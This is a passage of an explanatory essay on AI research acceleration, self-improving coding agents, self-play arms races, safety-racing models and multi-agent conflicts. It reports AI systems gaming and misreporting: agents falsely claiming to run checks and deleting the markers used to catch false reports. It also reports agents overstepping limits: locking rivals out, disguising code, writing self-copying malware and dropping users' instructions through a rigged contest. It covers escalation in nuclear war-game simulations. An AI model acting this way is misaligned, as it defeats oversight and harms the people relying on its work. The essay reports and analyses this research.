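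The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

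In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about automated research, partly because the sample was small. METR has since tried a more controlled method. In a pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

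### Programs that rewrite themselves

In most laboratories, people transfer improvements from one AI system to the next, but some experimental programs improve themselves. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

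Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model never changes, but the program does, in a loop:

1. **Pick a parent.** The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one to modify. It favours versions with high scores and few descendants.
2. **Propose a change.** A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement, such as a better tool for editing files.
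3. **Make the change.** The parent edits a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the copy.** The new version attempts a few coding problems, then more if it does well.
5. **Keep it and repeat.** The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on a test of fixing real software, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The archive helped because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. When the researchers built each version only on the latest one, the gains were much smaller.

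The researchers chose the tests, and the agents learned to satisfy them. Some agents falsely reported running checks on their code, so the researchers added a score for honest reporting. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. The researchers found this out by reading its changes. A system that could also rewrite the test could have gotten the same score more easily.

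Coding suits self-improvement unusually well because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself, which isn't true of skills such as reviewing scientific papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system also edit its procedure for proposing changes. They tested it on coding, paper review, grading mathematical proofs and designing rewards for robots. It developed useful techniques, such as keeping a memory of past attempts, that carried over to new kinds of task. People still supplied the tasks and the scores, and the system did not retrain the underlying language model, which provides most of its ability.

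### Does each improvement speed up the next?

A loop can keep going without speeding up, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, analyse this using a key quantity, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do.

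If *S* is software quality and *R* is all the research effort so far, then *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. Each doubling of *S* therefore requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes that many times as much new effort as the last. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once software quality has doubled, they do research twice as fast. The time for each doubling is then

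2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times the time for the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, until something else limits it, and slows down when *r* is below 1, even though AI does all the work. The change in pace is small at first. After one doubling at *r* = 1.2, the next takes five and a third months instead of six, which would be hard to notice in real data.

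Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. It is harder to estimate *r* for large AI models, because laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time and nobody knows how much each contributed. The value of *r* should fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow, so a value above 1 today doesn't mean that the acceleration will last.

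### The limit set by computing power

In the formula, doubling AI labour doubles research output, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

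Choosing experiments better loosens this limit. If AI also reaches the same result with 2.3 times less chip time, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, the project goes about 3.7 times faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better experimental judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks used one chip and gave quick feedback, while frontier research uses many thousands of chips and often takes weeks to produce a result.

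The METR assessment gives some evidence about how much a shortage of chips limits progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in its computing power. This counts against economists who expected the shortage to cancel out almost any gain in labour. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and some methods may be discoverable only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that an accelerating loop could "still go either way". Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster. Mowshowitz is more alarmed by the same report, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

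### Who sets the pace?

AI's effects on society may spread more slowly than AI research advances. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work to make use of it. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments and companies to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

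This argument is more convincing for a hospital than for an AI laboratory. In a single summer, OpenAI's researchers went from using less than one agent-day per human workday to more than three. They know the tools, can change their own procedures and compete with rivals who are doing the same. Institutions could therefore slow AI's effects on everyone else but do little to slow the research loop.

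Some leaders of AI laboratories want to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

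Such a pact needs a common measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.)

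Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and keep advancing.

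Limiting one kind of model or training may redirect research more than it slows it. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure computers after early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chip capacity used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

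### Who chooses the direction of research?

At least at OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share, though every type had grown since January. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

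Tests of judgement suggest that this division of labour is not just habit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

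People can keep making the large decisions and still lose influence by leaving the small ones to AI systems. If an agent runs a hundred experiments and brings five results to a researcher, the researcher makes the final choice, but the agent has already ruled out the other ninety-five. AI systems now make many such choices, and on well-defined problems they make some of them better than experts do. They don't yet choose which problems the laboratories work on, and they would have to do that before we could say they drive the competition between laboratories.

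## Do competing learning systems drive each other into arms races?

Self-rewriting programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improve against a fixed test, so their progress stops when they pass it. A rival that also learns is a test that keeps getting harder. If each side's improvement forces the other to improve or take more risk, the result is an arms race. Researchers have produced arms races between learning systems in the laboratory, but they have also seen competitors cycle through the same strategies or diverge.

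### Learning from a copy

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how an opponent gives a learner more to learn. A single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a program that finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones in turn, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

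Self-play provides a second player by repeating three steps:

1. **Play.** The program plays many games against its current self or a saved earlier version.
2. **Update.** The learning algorithm makes moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely.
3. **Save.** The new version joins the pool of opponents.

A program that trains against a copy of itself faces an opponent of about the right strength. A beginner who plays a grandmaster loses whatever he tries, so he can't learn from the results which of his moves were better. Against a copy, a program wins about half its games, and even a small improvement shows up in the results. If the program has a weakness, the copy can learn to exploit it, and the program then has to learn to fix it.

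Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of challenges that arises in this way an "autocurriculum". With an autocurriculum, researchers don't have to design every new task by hand. Self-play produced the first backgammon program that could compete with human experts, and later AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go. A related program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard sequences of Go moves that people had worked out over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own variations.

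### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from an OpenAI experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each moment, the hiders scored +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

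At first the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the race to end at that point, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

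The agents found other gaps in the rules. Packt Hub, relaying OpenAI's list of surprises, reports that hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting the contact physics, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders took a box and kept running away with it. In a variant where the hiders had to guard food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

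This race depended on the surroundings and the training setup. With fixed starting positions and no interior walls, only two stages appeared, and runs that learned from too little experience at a time never reached the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues doubted that the agents would get past six stages even in the full version, because the space allowed a limited number of strategies. The skills also carried over poorly to five other tests in the same simulated world, such as counting hidden objects or placing boxes on marked spots. Hide-and-seek training gave a modest advantage on three and none on the other two.

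### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) staged an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory, typically 8,000 cells. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last one running wins. The memory holds both code and data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that crashes the opponent. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" through memory, some copy themselves, and others scan for the enemy before attacking.

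A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. The search program kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that one early success didn't crowd out other approaches. In each round it searched for a warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

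Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. The language model's unaided attempts beat 1.7% of them on average. A separate search against each opponent produced specialists that together beat or tied 96.3% of them. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%, because it had adapted to one opponent.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 longer contests and tested the champions against 317 human warriors that had not been used in the search. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied more of these warriors. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80% and tied another 4%. Champions from separate contests also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers call this convergence weak because it appears only in averages over many runs.

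The winners became more general only in that they coped with unfamiliar opponents in the same game, whereas the hide-and-seek tests measured skill at a different task. The Core War race was also one-sided, because old champions stayed frozen while new ones adapted to them, and the language model itself learned nothing. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the method to find weaknesses in real software before attackers do, though attackers could use it too.

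### Going round in circles

A program can keep beating its latest rival without getting any better. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After each round of many games, training multiplies the probability of each move by one plus that move's average score.

Suppose the program starts with rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 and its probability rises to 25% × 1.25 = 31%. Scissors averages −0.25 and falls to 19%. Rock breaks even and stays at 50%. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to win more often than it loses, and then rock does.

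| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| 8 | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| 12 | 56% | under 1% | 43% |

The only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the program is moving away from it. Smaller steps wouldn't bring it there. The probabilities *R*, *P* and *S* have proportional growth rates of *S* − *P*, *R* − *S* and *P* − *R*. These rates add up to zero, so with very small steps the product *R* × *P* × *S* never changes. The product starts at 0.031 and is 0.037 at the equilibrium, so the program circles the equilibrium forever at the same distance. Larger steps shrink the product, which is why the swings in the table get wider.

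The program's record would look like steady progress even though its versions beat each other in a cycle: the version from round 12 beats the one from round 8, which beats the one from round 4, which beats the one from round 12.

Leibo and colleagues warn that self-play can fall into such a loop whenever a program forgets how to beat its old opponents. Developers usually prevent this by training the program against a large and varied set of earlier versions. Against a pool with equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, no move has an advantage, so training doesn't push the program to switch from one to the next. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues counted trios of champions in which each beat one of the others and lost to the third. Training new warriors against up to ten past champions, instead of just the latest, reduced the number of these trios by 77%. Developers can choose a program's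 opponents in a laboratory, but a pricing program in a real market competes only against its rivals' current versions.

### Competitors that drift apart

Prediction programs compete for users and learn from the data of the users they win. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) models this competition. Each program starts with a small random sample of data. Users then arrive one at a time and each picks a program, and only that program learns the right answer for that user.

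A number *α* measures how well users can tell which predictor will be right for them. If one of two predictors is right and the other is wrong, a user picks the right one with probability

e^*α* / (e^*α* + 1)

which is 50% when *α* is 0 and 88% when *α* is 2. By chance, one predictor starts out slightly better for some group. More of that group choose it, it learns more about them, and it improves for them while falling behind on everyone else. When four neural networks competed to recognise five hand postures and users were well informed, each network became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. No company had chosen a niche. "This happens because of the feedback dynamics of the competition," Ginart told Stanford HAI, in *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020).

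Ginart and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of predictor with perfectly informed users, the average error over the whole population with *k* competitors can be at least 2*k* / (*k* + 1) times that of a single predictor without competition. That is a third more error with two competitors and nearly twice as much with many. Users may still benefit, because they can choose the predictor that suits them. In one test, users got the best predictions with sixteen competitors, because fewer gave them less choice and more left each predictor with too little data. The theorem describes the worst case, and the model leaves out companies that buy data or merge.

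Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, found that habit can make the problem much worse. If at least half of users' choices follow habit instead of quality, there are markets in which some predictor performs arbitrarily badly across the whole population, even though a good model for everyone exists, because the predictor can't learn about users it never sees. They propose that predictors query their rivals and learn from the answers, much as some developers train language models on other models' output. This works if the predictor knows which rival is the market leader, or if most of its rivals are good. It would also make the competitors more alike, so they might share the same mistakes.

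### Racing at the expense of safety

In hide-and-seek and Core War, each side could respond to its rival only by getting better. In a race to build a powerful technology, a team can also respond by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a model with five quantities:

- ***n*** is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
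- ***c*** is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
- ***µ*** measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- ***s*** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- ***e*** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

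Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is, and suppose both choose safety *s*. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so turning a loss into a win gains *es*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs *ε*/2. At the equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

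*es* / *µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ* / (2*e*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both took full precautions, but then either could gain by taking slightly fewer.

With *n* teams, the safety level becomes *µ* / (*ne*). The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *µ* = 1:

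| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk here, and so does adding teams, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

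More surprisingly, information raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety to *s* − Δ. That isn't worth doing if *s* − Δ is at most (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader keeps its lead only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. A leader with a small gap must therefore keep its safety low to stay ahead.

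### When restraint can last

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Real competitors can watch each other and respond, which is how the two coffee shops could sustain high prices or human review. In September, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled two firms that can respond to each other in this way. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier".

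Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* in between. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever AI is ahead. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*.

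If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk of disaster. Two firms that start level with safety research can then face three situations:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is worth the risk to both, and they can't sustain restraint.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
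- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium but racing flat out for ever is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. Whether they slow down depends on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

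Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new models before release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, and in part of the middle range restraint survives only if that delay is short. The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to check that a rival is holding back. Publishing capabilities therefore probably helps when firms can still respond to one another, but it may do harm in a final sprint.

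Restraint is also possible under some conditions in other recent models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues (2026) model two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Whether self-interest favours a pause depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more pessimistic about crowded markets, finding that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a good policy may combine a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as speed.

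### What changes when the racers are learning systems?

All these models assume that the racers treat a disaster as a loss. A learning system responds only to what its reward measures or what training has led it to pursue. If the disaster harms someone else and doesn't affect the system's reward, the loss term in Armstrong and colleagues' equation disappears, and the system's best safety level is zero. The hiders that ran away with a box did so when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

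Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. A system with a relative goal, like the language models that gave up points to hurt a peer, could have that preference without anyone choosing it. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a fixed draw, but self-play can make systems more capable as they compete. Finally, the arms-race models assume that players find the equilibrium, which learners may fail to do even in rock-paper-scissors.

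Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game that researchers had already tried on people. In each round, two companies each choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps and pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random. The company in front wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, and this risk rises with its share of Unsafe choices. For a company that always chose Unsafe, the risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

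People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and the three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. A standard evolutionary model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the two lower risk levels and almost none at the highest. When Pham and colleagues framed the game as a technology race, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose Safe every time at all three risk levels.

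That model may not have understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues audited only this model in such detail, and it is much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Still, a model can make sensible-looking choices in a race without being able to predict their consequences.

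*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in the original experiment responded to the other player's previous move, and that those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Some language models showed a similar pattern, but it was easy to reverse. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

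A threat to race can restrain a rival only if the rival responds to it. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. The models' play was also much more uniform than people's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while all the Claude Opus 5 games fell into two. If many companies delegated such decisions to the same model, they could all hold back or all race, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

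## What do AI agents do when their instructions clash?

AI agents at work can become rivals by accident when different people give them conflicting instructions, whereas the companies in a race game know they are rivals. One agent can then undo the work of another that isn't trying to outdo anyone. In 2026, Anthropic staged a conflict of this kind between agents that controlled real software. Other researchers have had language models play the leaders of hostile countries.

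### One program, three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). They told all three to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, but gave each a different target language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no copy had any information about the others. They watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each Claude model tested.

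Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own code as another agent's. They also wrote increasingly aggressive malware that could copy itself. The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
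- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the agents reached none of these.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a few trusted partners.) In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in.

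The 98% figure counts only how each run ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not reliably more cooperative, since an agent that is better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner. The newest models did reach far more truces than the oldest, so this warning is mainly about what agents do before a truce. If the program were a live service, an hour of lockouts could take it offline even if the agents later settled their conflict.

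### Why didn't they stop and ask?

Agents generally keep working until they finish a task or hit an obstacle they can't get past. More capable agents can work longer partly because they get past more obstacles without help. In this experiment, the obstacle was another agent. An agent whose program stopped running could have asked a person who else was using the machine. Instead it took the interruption for an attack and defended its work. The other agents took that defense for an attack on their own work, and each response gave the others more reason to think they were dealing with an enemy.

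Some agents considered that they might be harming people's work. A Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the other two accounts was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. Anthropic attributes the worst spirals, in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to the agents failing to consider what the others were trying to do. Telling the agents about each other at the start would test this explanation. If they still fought, their persistence would matter more than misunderstanding.

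### Letting a contest decide

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the three versions of the program performed. One agent working in Rust proposed that everyone agree on an objective test, but noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program.

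The contest ended the fight, but two agents abandoned their users' instructions without permission. A user might want Go because the rest of the team knows it, which a speed test can't measure. Anthropic counts a run as a truce whether the agents called in a person or settled it themselves, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often people got to decide. Agents that readily make deals with each other can also make deals that harm other people, as in Anthropic's pricing experiment, where competing sellers colluded.

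### The commitment problem

A contest settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result. Two agents that would both gain from a truce may fail to reach one because neither can guarantee that it will keep it (the commitment problem).

Suppose the Rust and Go agents are fighting over the program, and winning is worth 100 points to each. If they fight on, each has an even chance of winning but wastes work worth 20 points, so it averages 30 points. If both stand down and a person picks a version at random, each averages 50. But to stand down, an agent has to give the other its access back. If the other agent then attacks, it wins easily and gets 90 points, and the one that stood down gets nothing.

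| | Go stands down | Go fights on |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust stands down** | Rust 50, Go 50 | Rust 0, Go 90 |
| **Rust fights on** | Rust 90, Go 0 | Rust 30, Go 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and promising to stand down doesn't help, because a promise changes none of the numbers.

A penalty does change them. If a supervisor takes 45 points from any agent that attacks one that has stood down, the attacker gets only 45, which is less than the 50 it would get from the truce. Neither agent now gains by cheating, but each still gets nothing if it stands down and the other doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the other agent stands down, standing down is the better choice when

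50*q* > 45*q* + 30(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 6/7, or about 86%.

Two agents that both prefer the truce will therefore keep fighting if each is only 80% sure that the other will stop. A supervisor can solve this by suspending both agents' access at the same time, so neither has to stop first.

Anthropic calls the contest a "commitment device", an arrangement that binds the parties to a later choice. But the agents had negotiated it themselves and no outside authority could enforce it, so it depended on the losers keeping their word. The agents may also have found it easier to agree because they were copies of one model, and Anthropic's experiments on conformity found that such copies tend to act alike. Agents from three different companies might have less reason to trust each other.

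### Simulated nuclear crises

Commitment is also a central problem in nuclear strategy, and researchers have used language models to simulate nuclear crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three situations.

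The countries built up their armed forces whichever model controlled them and in every situation, including one that began without conflict. They often escalated in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, they made up about 7% of its actions. All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept.

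*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two a random accident built into the rules turned a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated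 only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

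The models also had little reason to trust each other's promises of restraint. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than announced. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude recognised that the two were in a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway. It reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

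### Is it the model or the game?

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to how much more extreme it is, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Making concessions is usually a losing move under these rules, so the models' refusal to make any is weak evidence that they would refuse in a real crisis.

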